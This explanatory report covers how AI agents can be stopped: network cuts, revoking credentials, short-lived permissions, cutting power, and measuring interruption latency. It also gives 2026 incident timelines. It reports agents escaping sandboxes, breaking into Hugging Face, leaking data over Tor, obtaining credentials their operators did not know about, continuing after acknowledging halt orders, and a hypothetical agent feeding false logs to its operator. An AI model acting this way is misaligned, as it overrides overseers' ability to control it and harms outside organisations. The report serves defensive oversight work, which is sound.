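If the shop reaches its agent's model through the model developer's service, the developer can stop answering the agent's requests by blocking the shop's account, without touching the shop's computers. The harness then has no new tool calls to carry out. Everything the harness has already started keeps running, as do any helper agents that use a different account or a different developer's model.

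Some harnesses can call models from several companies and switch automatically when one stops responding. This keeps a business running during an outage, but it can also undo a stop within seconds. An operator who plans to stop a system at the model's servers needs to disable automatic switching or have every provider refuse the harness's requests.

Developers can also withhold particular kinds of output. According to Perez, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sorted requests by subject and sent those touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. After the government's June order, the company trained another classifier to block the bypass at issue before restoring access.

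Such filters work best when the danger is visible in the request, so they would do little for the shop. A request to refund a customer looks much the same whether the old system charged that customer once or twice, and the developer can't check which happened without the shop's accounts.

### Copies on other people's machines

A developer can control inference only when the model runs on its own servers or on servers whose owner will cooperate. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware with third-party software. Users' requests then never pass through the developer's servers, and the developer has no account to close or credential to revoke.

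The developer can't build a dependable stop into the file either. The weights are numbers that other software reads to calculate the model's output, so they can't contact the developer for permission. A developer could train the model to stop working when it receives a particular message, but the person running it could block the message or train the model further until it no longer responded to it. Withdrawing the licence makes continued use unlawful but doesn't prevent it. Deleting the original download stops new copies from that source but doesn't affect existing ones.

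A developer can also lose control of a model whose weights it has not published. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its model for private use. A mid-sized firm trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut the agent down if it gets out of control.

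Finding every copy would also be hard. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run at sites that are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

Developers cannot shut down downloaded copies of a model, which limits what a law can reasonably ask of them. The shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models under the developer's control, and so would have excluded those copies. A requirement that covered them too would in effect be a rule about whether to publish weights at all, since no developer could comply after release.

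Others can still stop copies. The owner of a machine can end the copy on it, a cloud company can close a customer's account, and outside services can refuse an agent's requests whichever model produced them. Perez also cites proposals for off-switches in chips, including one by James Petrie from 2025. Such a switch wouldn't need the developer's involvement, but it would work only on chips that have it, and someone would have to decide who could use it.

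### Cutting network access

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*), after several incidents in which AI systems had taken actions nobody had approved. The NCSC wrote that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency said this may take more than stopping the AI process. It called for controls that can rapidly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure running the model.

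Blocking the network keeps the agent from reaching databases, payment companies and other agents, while blocking its connection to the model stops new tool calls from reaching the harness. When the model runs on a developer's remote servers, closing the outside connection does both. When the organisation runs the model on its own internal network, an agent cut off from the internet can keep computing and changing files on that network, so the operator needs a separate way to break the link to the model. The NCSC advises keeping the agent's execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services apart where possible, which makes that link easier to break.

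Much of the advice concerns limits set before anything goes wrong. Agents should run in a sandbox, an enclosure that controls which local and network resources they can reach. The network should allow only connections on an approved list. Where a list is too coarse, a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic, can hold unusual communications until a person approves them. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access with a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

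These limits also make a later stop easier. If the shop's agent can reach only the two databases and the payment company, the operator has only those connections to close. Running the agent on dedicated hardware removes the main objection to switching off the host machine, because no other work is interrupted.

Lu notes that a network rule can block an agent's access to the public internet without any knowledge of how the agent plans to complete its task. But the rule has to be right, and Anthropic's containment failures came through routes its rules allowed. The NCSC warns that agents may find configuration mistakes or vulnerabilities in the controls, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks.

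The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to make a stop of this kind in July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, its monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access. Ending only that agent's run would have been quicker to arrange, but similar tests would have kept running before anyone knew how the agent had got out. Neither stopping the evaluations nor disabling access by itself removed the proposed change, which was already on GitHub.

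A network cut can also lock out the operator. If the operator monitors and commands the agent over the blocked connection, nobody can check what is still running inside, so the operator needs a separate management connection that the agent can't use. Because a missing signal can start new work, the operator should also look for such triggers on the far side of the boundary before closing it.

The NCSC describes its August advice as interim, expects formal guidance to replace it, and says that effective practices will probably change as the evidence develops. The measures are mostly long-established computer security practices applied to agents, which is a reason for some confidence in them. However, the two published accounts of the advice include no measurements of how well these measures stop an agent.

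### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential can be as precise as stopping the harness. If each job has its own credential, the shop could cancel its agent's access to the payment company without affecting the database move. If the agent shares a password with the shop's accounting staff, revoking it locks them out as well. This is one reason the NCSC wants every agent to have its own identity, separate from human users and other systems, with only the permissions its task requires.

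Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't always end its access at once. Many services check a credential only when a connection opens, so an agent that is already logged in may stay logged in. Some credentials are digitally signed tokens that contain an expiry time. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but it may keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. The NCSC lists authenticated sessions, along with passwords and keys, among the things an agent could misuse. An operator who revokes a key should therefore also end the sessions opened with it.

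Credentials that the operator doesn't know about are a harder problem. Colgan and colleagues report that agents in testing have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. In their hypothetical case, the agent creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so no complete inventory of its access exists. The operator can revoke every credential it knows about and still leave the agent with access.

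The NCSC suggests sending an agent's requests through a proxy, which adds the credential and passes each request on. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't copy the credential to another machine or give it to a helper. The operator can end access by closing the proxy. The proxy protects only the credentials it holds, and an agent that can open new accounts elsewhere doesn't need them.

### Permission that expires

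The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. An ordinary credential works until someone successfully revokes it, so the agent keeps its access if the stop message fails to arrive. If the credential is short-lived, the agent loses access at expiry unless the credential is renewed, even if the message never arrives.

Suppose the shop's agent has a credential for the payment company that lasts 60 seconds, and asks a renewal service for a new one every 30 seconds. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the NCSC.) When the operator orders a stop, the renewal service starts refusing requests. The agent's current credential then lasts another 30 to 60 seconds, depending on when the agent last renewed it, or 45 seconds on average. This works whether or not the agent cooperates, and the operator doesn't have to reach the agent, its helpers or the payment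 company.

At 1,000 refunds an hour, the agent could send about 17 more in the worst case. With a 15-minute credential it could send 250. The lifetime of the credential therefore sets an upper limit on how long the agent can make new requests, as long as four conditions hold:

- the payment company checks the expiry time on every request, not just at login
- its clock agrees with the renewal service's clock
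- the agent has no other credential
- the agent can't issue credentials to itself.

The limit applies only to new requests. A refund that the payment company accepted in the fifty-ninth second may still go through later, so interruption latency, which is measured up to the last effect, can be longer than 60 seconds.

The stop order still has to reach the renewal service. If that order is lost and the service renews automatically for any agent that asks, the agent keeps its access indefinitely. The service should therefore renew access only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue from the operator or a monitoring system. A break in communication at any point then leads to a stop. The worst-case delay becomes 60 seconds plus the time the service waits before treating the signal as lost.

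The drawback is that ordinary faults stop agents too. If the renewal service fails, every agent that depends on it loses access within 60 seconds, including those behaving well, and many will be in the middle of a task. The longest outage through which agents can be sure to keep access is the credential's lifetime minus the renewal interval, or 30 seconds for 60-second credentials renewed every 30 seconds.

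| Credential lifetime | Renewal interval | Longest access after renewals stop | Longest outage without loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Agents that renew their credentials more often can survive a somewhat longer outage of the renewal service without making a stop take longer, but they generate more traffic. A group of 1,200 agents makes 40 requests a second if each agent renews every 30 seconds, and 120 a second if each renews every 10. Surviving a still longer outage requires credentials that last longer, which makes a stop slower. A second renewal service would make outages rarer, but a stop order must then reach both services, or an agent that one of them refuses may get a new credential from the other.

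The right lifetime depends on whether losing access or letting bad behaviour continue would do more harm. A short lifetime makes sense for the refund agent, because losing access for a few minutes does little harm. For an agent that controls cooling in a hospital, suddenly losing access could be more dangerous than another minute of bad behaviour. Such an agent needs a replacement ready to take over when its permission lapses, as Lu requires for services that must stay running.

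### Outside services

The payment company can reject the agent's refunds and perhaps cancel those still in its queue. It doesn't need the shop's harness or the model's developer to do this, so it is a useful fallback when everything on the shop's side has failed. But it sees only the payment part of the job, so it wouldn't know if the agent went on rewriting customer records.

It also needs a reason to act, and a way to check that a caller who wants all refunds frozen represents the shop. A contact and a method of verification are easy to arrange in advance, but setting them up during an incident could take longer than any other step in the stop.

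The outside service often has no relationship with the agent's operator. Hugging Face couldn't ask OpenAI to stop the agents behind the July break-in, because it didn't know whose they were. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' traffic easy for strangers to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up or by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. That would help with an agent that strays by accident, but not with one that disguises its traffic, as the agent in AISI's test did by using Tor.

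Stopping a system doesn't affect actions it has already completed. Lu notes that shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has left the test environment. An operator can ask the other organisation to reverse the change, but that organisation may be unwilling or its systems may not allow it.

### Electrical power

People often propose cutting the power as a last resort for stopping an AI system. Colgan and colleagues examined whether American authorities could do this to a system that had escaped its deployer's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly and lawfully today, and they called disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

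Cutting the power is difficult partly for physical reasons. Officials would have to find the building where the agent is running, which may be one of many small sites. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events that the white paper cites. A utility that disconnects the right facility may therefore only move it onto its generators. The cut would also affect everyone else who uses the building, which is why Colgan and colleagues call it the least precise and most costly response.

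If the private companies involved don't act voluntarily, a shutdown would realistically require a court order, which adds further delay. The authorities could instead try to force a network disconnection, but they would have to reach many private parties, including the companies that carry internet traffic and those that run the exchanges where networks meet. A single missed connection could leave the agent online. The white paper describes the legal powers for this as poorly suited, untested or both.

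This is consistent with Michael Vermeer's remark that stopping a system locally is technically trivial. An operator willing to shut down its own data centre can turn off both the grid supply and the generators, and can usually switch off just the machines concerned instead. The problem Colgan and colleagues describe arises when the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order to the operator would probably achieve more than one to the utility, because only the operator controls both sources of power.

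The white paper argues for planning a power shutdown to deal with intermediate dangers, where a moderately capable system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut it down. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and the developer or deployer would deal with a minor fault. In its hypothetical case, an agent spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The agent feeds false logs to the firm running it, so the firm's monitoring shows no sign of the attacks.

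Colgan and colleagues argue that the earlier measures might all fail together in such a case. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the system's own monitoring and credentials may be turned against its operator, or people may fail to agree in time that they have lost control. These failures would be unlikely to coincide if they were independent, but a capable agent could cause several of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. The argument is sound, but it rests on a constructed scenario, and Colgan and colleagues don't estimate how likely that scenario is.

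The paper's analysis covers only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power to one building is unlikely to work. An agent that reaches computers outside the United States would also be beyond the legal powers the paper examines.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Their hypothetical agent shows where the AI Kill Switch Act could fall short. The developer of the original model might be large enough for the bill to cover, but it doesn't control the agent. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent might well fall below the bill's revenue threshold. The data centre that rents space to the firm could stop the machines, but it isn't an AI company.

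## How interruption latency is defined and measured

Interruption latency here means the time from the stop order to the system's last effect. This is a working definition, because AI developers, lawmakers and standards bodies don't appear to share one.

Existing standards omit time or leave it vague. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, covers how a person or another outside controller takes control of an AI system. Its introduction gives no figure for the "reasonable time" within which this should ideally happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", but it doesn't limit how long those actions may continue after the order. Perez's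 theory of stopping also doesn't include speed among its four dimensions, which are what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.

*LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, found that benchmarks and academic papers define "latency" inconsistently, even for the ordinary speed of AI services.

### Definitions from neighbouring fields

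*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025), which covers speech models that can listen while they speak (full-duplex models), defines stop latency as the time from when a user starts talking over the model to when the model stops speaking. This definition works for speech because the effect ends when the sound does, but an agent's actions, such as refunds, can still be in progress after the agent stops producing output.

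The benchmark counts a long stop latency as correct when the user only murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, because the model should continue in those cases. Measurements of agents should also count unrequested stops, since a fast stop is good only if someone wanted it.

Pan's blog post *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* comes closer to a definition for agents. Pan uses "containment latency" for the time between "we decided to stop" and "it actually stopped", but doesn't say what has to end before an agent has actually stopped, and gives no sources for the post's figures.

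*AIR* (2026) measured a system that detects an agent's mistakes and repairs them while the agent works. It recorded three times:

- check time, from the triggering of a safety rule to the finding that an incident has occurred
- response time, for containing the incident and recovering from it
- eradication time, for writing a new rule to prevent a repeat.

This clock starts when a rule is triggered, so a harmful action that no rule covers adds nothing to the total. *AIR* also warns against comparing its results with the figures companies publish for ordinary computer break-ins. Those figures cover whole incidents and often run to days or months, while *AIR* timed single steps.

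### The four parts of a stop

It helps to divide the total into four parts, because different people can shorten each one. These definitions are again working ones.

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first sign of trouble appears | A person or monitoring program notices it | Nobody is watching, or nobody reads the alerts |
| Decision | A person or program notices the trouble | Someone with authority, or an automatic rule, issues the stop order | Unclear authority, doubts about the evidence |
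| Propagation | The order goes out | Every part of the system has received and applied it | Slow relays, parts that rarely check for orders |
| Run-down | Every part has applied the order | The system is quiescent | Commands under way, scheduled jobs, requests that outside services have accepted |

Interruption latency covers propagation and run-down, up to the last effect. If measurement starts at the first sign of trouble, the total also includes detection and decision. The last effect may come well before quiescence, for example when a leftover program runs for an hour without changing anything. But nobody can be sure which effect was the last until they confirm that the system is quiescent.

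Perez describes an escalator accident in which most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The button would probably have passed a test. Similarly, a company that measures latency from the stop order could report two seconds for an agent that had been doing damage all day.

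*Agentic RDZ* (2026) measured a similar set of parts, but in a case where an AI agent did the stopping. The agent managed a zone of radio spectrum, and its response to harmful interference consisted of detection, decision, actuation (carrying out the change) and verification. The reported median total over ten trials was 73.74 seconds. A simpler "reflex", which applied a protective action prepared in advance, needed only 0.14 milliseconds of computation. Its full response took longer because the system took readings every 100 milliseconds and the readings took time to arrive. The reflex was faster mostly because the decision had been made beforehand.

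The 73.74 seconds is the sum of the medians of the four parts, which may differ from the median of the totals. For example, if propagation takes 1, 2 and 9 seconds in three trials, and run-down takes 9, 1 and 2 seconds, each part has a median of 2 seconds and the medians add up to 4. The totals are 10, 3 and 11 seconds, with a median of 10. Testers should record the total for every trial and take the median of those totals.

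### How a stop order spreads

Many kill switches are feature flags, settings that programs check to see whether a function is on. Pan traces how a change to a flag might reach an agent. The operator's change takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the central service, and copying it to regional databases takes 1 to 3 seconds. A cache, which stores recent answers to save time, may keep returning the old setting for 30 to 60 seconds. The machines that run the agent may check for changes only once a minute, and a user's web browser can add another 30 to 60 seconds. If every step takes its maximum time, the change takes about three minutes to reach the agent.

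If a machine checks for a kill-switch order once a minute, the order waits half a minute on average, because it can arrive at any point between checks. Pan says that checking once a minute gives a kill switch a "one-minute floor", but for a single machine one minute is closer to the maximum delay.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured this kind of delay in a program that approves or rejects agents' requests. The program checked for revoked permissions every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to start rejecting every request. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) reports the same pattern for an agent that read its input once every eight passes through the model. The agent took 3.57 passes on average, and 7 at most, to register an interruption.

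A group of agents has stopped only when its slowest member has, so the average wait is misleading. If *n* agents check for a stop signal independently, each once every *P* seconds, the expected wait for the slowest is *P* × *n*/(*n* + 1). With a 60-second interval, the expected wait is 30 seconds for one agent, about 55 for ten and 59.9 for 700, so a large group almost always takes nearly the full interval.

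An order takes effect only when it reaches the program that enforces it. Under the *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a revoked key becomes invalid only when the program checking it detects the revocation, and nothing can retroactively invalidate actions completed before then. Delegation between agents adds further delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a group of ten, with three levels of delegation and a network delay of ten units of simulated time. The agents kept carrying out operations while the revocation spread.

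That simulation also included credentials with a budget of operations, 60 in the payment case. A budget limits residual actions directly, however long the stop order takes to arrive. If a shop issued its agent a credential good for 20 refunds, at most 20 could follow a lost stop order, as long as nothing renewed the credential.

### Where the clock ends

Joshi's Ctrl-C test shows how much measured latency depends on the end point, because the command kept running after the harness reported it aborted. Joshi sent the interrupt four seconds into the 30-second command, so the command could have kept running for up to about 26 seconds afterward.

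The table shows this test beside an invented stop at the online shop. At six in the evening, the shop instructs its agent to stop. The main harness acknowledges the instruction immediately, but the helper for German orders receives it late. The helper gets one more reply from the model and sends one more refund, which the payment company pays out two minutes after the shop's instruction.

| End point | Joshi's test | The shop |
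|---|---|---|
| The system acknowledges the order | At once | 0.3 seconds |
| The model produces its last output | Before the order | 11 seconds |
| The harness issues its last tool call | About 4 seconds before the order | 12 seconds |
| The last outside effect occurs | Up to about 26 seconds | 2 minutes, or 6 hours if the midnight refunds go out |

Joshi's harness stopped instantly by any of the top three measures, although a command was still running. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, and a buyer would not know about the command.

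The harness's exit is no more reliable as a sign that work has stopped. It was a good sign in the Ctrl-C trials only because the harness waited for its command to finish. But in 15 of 88 runs, Joshi found that programs started by the agent's tools were still running one second after the harness had exited, though Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted. In another run, the harness reported that a command had reached its three-second time limit, yet the command finished its work and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds.

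Acknowledgement can be misleading because a model may interpret the order correctly and still keep working. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, the two OpenAI models acknowledged the halt in all 20 trials where it arrived as a message in the conversation, but stopped in none. They tended to complete the remaining commands and write their summary before mentioning the request to stop.

A system also has to stay stopped. The speech benchmark *DuplexAct* (2026) measures how long a model takes to stop talking, then separately checks that it stays quiet while the user is still speaking. Agents need the same check over a longer period. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a pause with an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes on its own. An observer who watched such an agent for five minutes could mistake a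 ten-minute pause for a complete stop, so the observer should either inspect every timer or keep watching until the longest one has run out.

### How to measure a stop

Interruption latency has to be measured from outside the system. If Joshi had relied on the harness's own report, the test would have shown a perfect stop. A better method is to check the places where the system's actions take effect, such as the database's log, the payment company's records and the operating system's list of running programs. *Agentic RDZ* used this approach, checking each result against an independent capture of the radio signal. The shop could build a dummy payment service that records the time of each refund request, then stop the agent while it is sending requests to that service.

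When the order to stop leaves one computer and takes effect on another, any difference between their clocks becomes part of the measured latency. If each clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, a measured latency of 200 milliseconds could be anything from 100 to 300. The same error hardly matters for a two-minute stop. *Agentic RDZ* took all its timestamps from one computer, which avoids this problem. Imprecise timestamps are a bigger problem. If a payment company records only the minute of each refund, its log may not show whether a refund came before or after the order to stop. Joshi recommends counting requests by sequence number where possible, since a test can wrongly treat two events in the same millisecond as coming one after the other.

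Several figures are needed to describe the results. The median gives a typical stop. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of stops finish, and the maximum is the slowest stop observed. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) is a useful model for reporting, though it timed robots changing roles, mostly in simulation, and not an AI agent stopping. With 6,000 trials for each size of group, it reported these times in milliseconds:

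| Robots in the group | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 18.3 |

The breakdown by size shows that the typical time roughly triples between 10 robots and 100, which a single overall median would have hidden. The speech benchmark *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) reports only the mean stop latency for each kind of event, so readers can't tell a model that always takes one second from a model that usually takes half a second and occasionally takes ten. Small studies such as *Agentic RDZ*, which ran ten trials, have too little data to estimate a 99th percentile.

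Testers also have to decide what to do with trials that produce no stopping time. *DuplexLedger* (2026), another speech benchmark, reports the median, the 90th percentile and the share of stops within 800 milliseconds, but excludes samples without a valid measurement. This is reasonable for the samples in which the interruption never took place, but the same rule could also exclude the worst possible result, a sample in which the model talked until the recording ended.

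When a trial of an agent produces no latency measurement, its treatment should depend on the reason. If nobody sent the stop order, the trial is void and the tester can repeat it. If the observer's equipment failed, the tester should report a missing result. If the agent was still running when observation ended, the trial counts as unfinished, and its latency is longer than the time observed.

The choice can greatly change the result. For example, an agent might stop within 2 seconds in 90 of 100 trials and still be running after ten minutes in the other ten.

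| Measure | Unfinished trials dropped | Unfinished trials counted |
|---|---|---|
| Median | At most 2 seconds | At most 2 seconds |
| Share stopped within 5 seconds | 100% | 90% |
| 99th percentile | At most 2 seconds | More than 10 minutes |
| Maximum | At most 2 seconds | More than 10 minutes |

The median does not reflect these failures, because it stays the same until half the trials fail. The mean cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how long the ten unfinished trials would have lasted. If those trials were dropped, a change that made slow stops fail completely would make the system look faster, because those stops would no longer be counted.

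### Counting actions as well as seconds

A stop that takes 26 seconds may be harmless for an agent that sends one email an hour and disastrous for one that places a thousand orders a second. Results should therefore include both the latency and the number of residual actions.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* counts the actions agents took after a halt notice appeared in the output of their tools. In 120 trials with six models, the model could choose whether to obey the notice. The agents took 195 further actions, an average of 1.6 per trial, and stopped in only 28 trials. In another 120 trials, a program in the harness looked for the notice and ended the agent's cycle as soon as it appeared, and the agents took no further actions. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the design. The result confirms that the program worked with six real models but does not measure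 their willingness to stop.

That count covers only the actions an agent starts after the halt order. Joshi's harness would also have scored zero, despite the command that took effect after Ctrl-C. A full report should separately count actions the agent started after the order and actions it had already started that took effect later. It should also identify irreversible actions, because one deleted database does more harm than a hundred extra checks of a disk's free space.

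### Stopping 700 agents

Small delays and rare failures matter much more when there are many agents. A group of 700, about the number that joined the July attack on Hugging Face, would make 70 tool calls a second if each agent made one every ten seconds. A stop that took 30 seconds would then allow 2,100 more calls.

If each agent has a 99% chance of stopping within 5 seconds, independently of the others, then on average seven of the 700 will miss the limit. The chance that all 700 stop in time is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each agent to miss the limit no more than about once in 70,000 stop orders.

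Seven agents still make 42 calls a minute. If each agent, including the new ones, could start another every minute, there would be more than 700 again within seven minutes.

Real failures are rarely so independent. Agents may run on the same machine, depend on the same network or receive their orders from the same service. The table keeps each agent's 99% chance but changes which agents fail together.

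| What fails together | Average number missing the limit | Chance that all 700 stop in time | What happens in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each agent fails separately | 7 | About 0.1% | Usually 2 to 12 agents keep running |
| The 50 agents on one machine | 7 | About 87% | At least 50 keep running |
| All 700, through one stop service | 7 | 99% | All 700 keep running |

An operator who tested agents one at a time would measure 99% in every row, and would have to test stopping the whole group to see how the rows differ. When agents share a cause of failure, a completely successful stop is more likely, but a failure is much larger. Whether that is worse depends on what the remaining agents can do. If one survivor could restart all the others, the operator would be better off with the single stop service, which leaves no survivors 99% of the time. If harm grows faster than the number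 of agents left running, the small chance of missing all 700 may be the greater danger.

Asking the model to stop is especially likely to make many agents fail together. In the 120 trials where models could choose, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20. If 700 agents use the same model, many will probably respond to an order to stop in the same way.

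A second stopping method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent methods that each miss 1% of agents would together miss one in 10,000, which raises the chance of stopping all 700 to about 93%. If both methods send their stop commands over the same network, a network failure disables both.

### How fast a stop needs to be

An operator can calculate a time limit for stopping a system by dividing the harm it will accept by the harm the system can do per second. Pan uses the same quantities to estimate the minimum cost of an incident. An agent that makes 50 requests a second at five cents each costs $2.50 for every second the stop takes.

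Suppose the shop's agent sends 1,000 refunds an hour, worth $30 each. If every refund is wrong, the shop loses about $8.33 a second. A shop willing to lose $500 has 60 seconds to stop the agent, including the time for detection and decision, because the losses start with the first wrong refund. If monitoring takes 30 seconds to raise an alert and an employee takes 20 to respond, ten seconds remain for propagation and run-down. Waiting for a 60-second credential to expire could then take too long. Throttling the agent to 100 refunds an hour would extend the 60-second limit to ten minutes.

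This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. An agent that copies itself does damage at an increasing rate, so its limit is shorter than one calculated from the starting rate. Some harm, such as the deletion of a database, happens all at once, and stopping the agent after the command has run can't prevent it. The operator has to require approval before the command runs.

Pan argues that a feature has no kill switch if stopping it takes longer than it takes to do its damage. This goes too far, since even a late stop prevents whatever would have happened next. The post's practical advice is better. It recommends several kinds of stop with different speeds:

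- a check inside the agent's own program, which receives orders directly and acts within milliseconds to a few seconds
- a setting for the whole group of agents, which takes seconds to a minute
- a new release of the software without the agent, which takes minutes to tens of minutes.

Pan would let the fastest stopping method trigger automatically, for example when the number of actions or the cost passes a set level. Staff instructions should give the measured stopping time for each method, so staff know when to stop waiting and try the next one.

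### Moving the guard back

Machine safety engineers face the same problem and often solve it by placing safeguards far enough from the danger that the machine can stop before a person reaches it. The international standard ISO 13855 covers this placement for safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when a person breaks a beam. Its 2010 edition gives the basic formula as *S* = *K* × *T* + *C*. *S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the total stopping time, including the sensor's response. *C* is an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the sensor reacts.

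At the standard's walking speed of 1,600 millimetres a second, a machine that stops in half a second needs a distance of 800 millimetres plus *C*. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to three-quarters of a second, the distance grows to 1,200 millimetres plus *C*, and engineers who can't shorten the stop have to move the guard back.

An agent's operator can create the same margin by delaying the agent's actions. If the shop needs two minutes to notice a problem and complete a stop, it can hold every refund in a queue for three minutes and have the stop order cancel any refunds still there. The first wrong refund will still be in the queue when the stop takes effect, so it won't be paid. Customers wait three minutes longer for their money, which most won't notice.

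The comparison is limited because an agent's stopping time depends on what it is doing when the order arrives. A machine's stopping time changes little from day to day, so an engineer can measure it and place the guard accordingly. The light curtain also stops the machine automatically, so *T* doesn't include time for a person to decide whether to stop it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

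The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software kept sending mistaken orders. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending orders without tracking whether customers' requests had already been filled. The servers sent millions of orders over about 45 minutes.

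Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If it had been willing to lose $1 million, it would have had about six seconds to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop the orders. The EU's later rule on algorithmic trading allows five seconds for the alert alone. No person could reliably have made the decision and stopped the orders in the remaining second, so Knight would have needed an automatic limit. Six seconds is a rough figure, because the losses didn't build up evenly and depended partly on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

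The 45-minute figure also depends on when the clock starts. According to the SEC, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error, starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. Measured from the first email, the failure lasted more than two hours.

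One attempt to fix the problem increased the damage. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers then began to run the faulty old code as well. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own.

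## How long it took to notice and stop AI systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack that gives the times of many events to the minute. OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing the test network weeks earlier and had let the tests continue.

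### Warnings before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one and turned Artifactory into a message board. On 26 May, agents found a way to make Artifactory fetch other internet content for them. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission.

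On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, the test of hacking skills. They found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Detection had worked by then, so the rest of the delay came from deciding how to respond. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so activity that would look like an attack elsewhere may have looked normal to the people on call. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

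The day before that alert, agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They overloaded it late on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. A rebuilt version came online on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt version too.

The first leak from Hugging Face's servers came two weeks after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. But stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the attack, since the agents got out again within a day of the July restart.

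### The attack and its discovery

| Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 9 July, 02:28 |
| First leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 |
| First agent command run on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 |
| Hugging Face detects the attack | Between 11 and 13 July, hour unknown |
| Last recorded action | 13 July, 14:14 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | 16 July |
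| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own network | 19 July, 12:03 |
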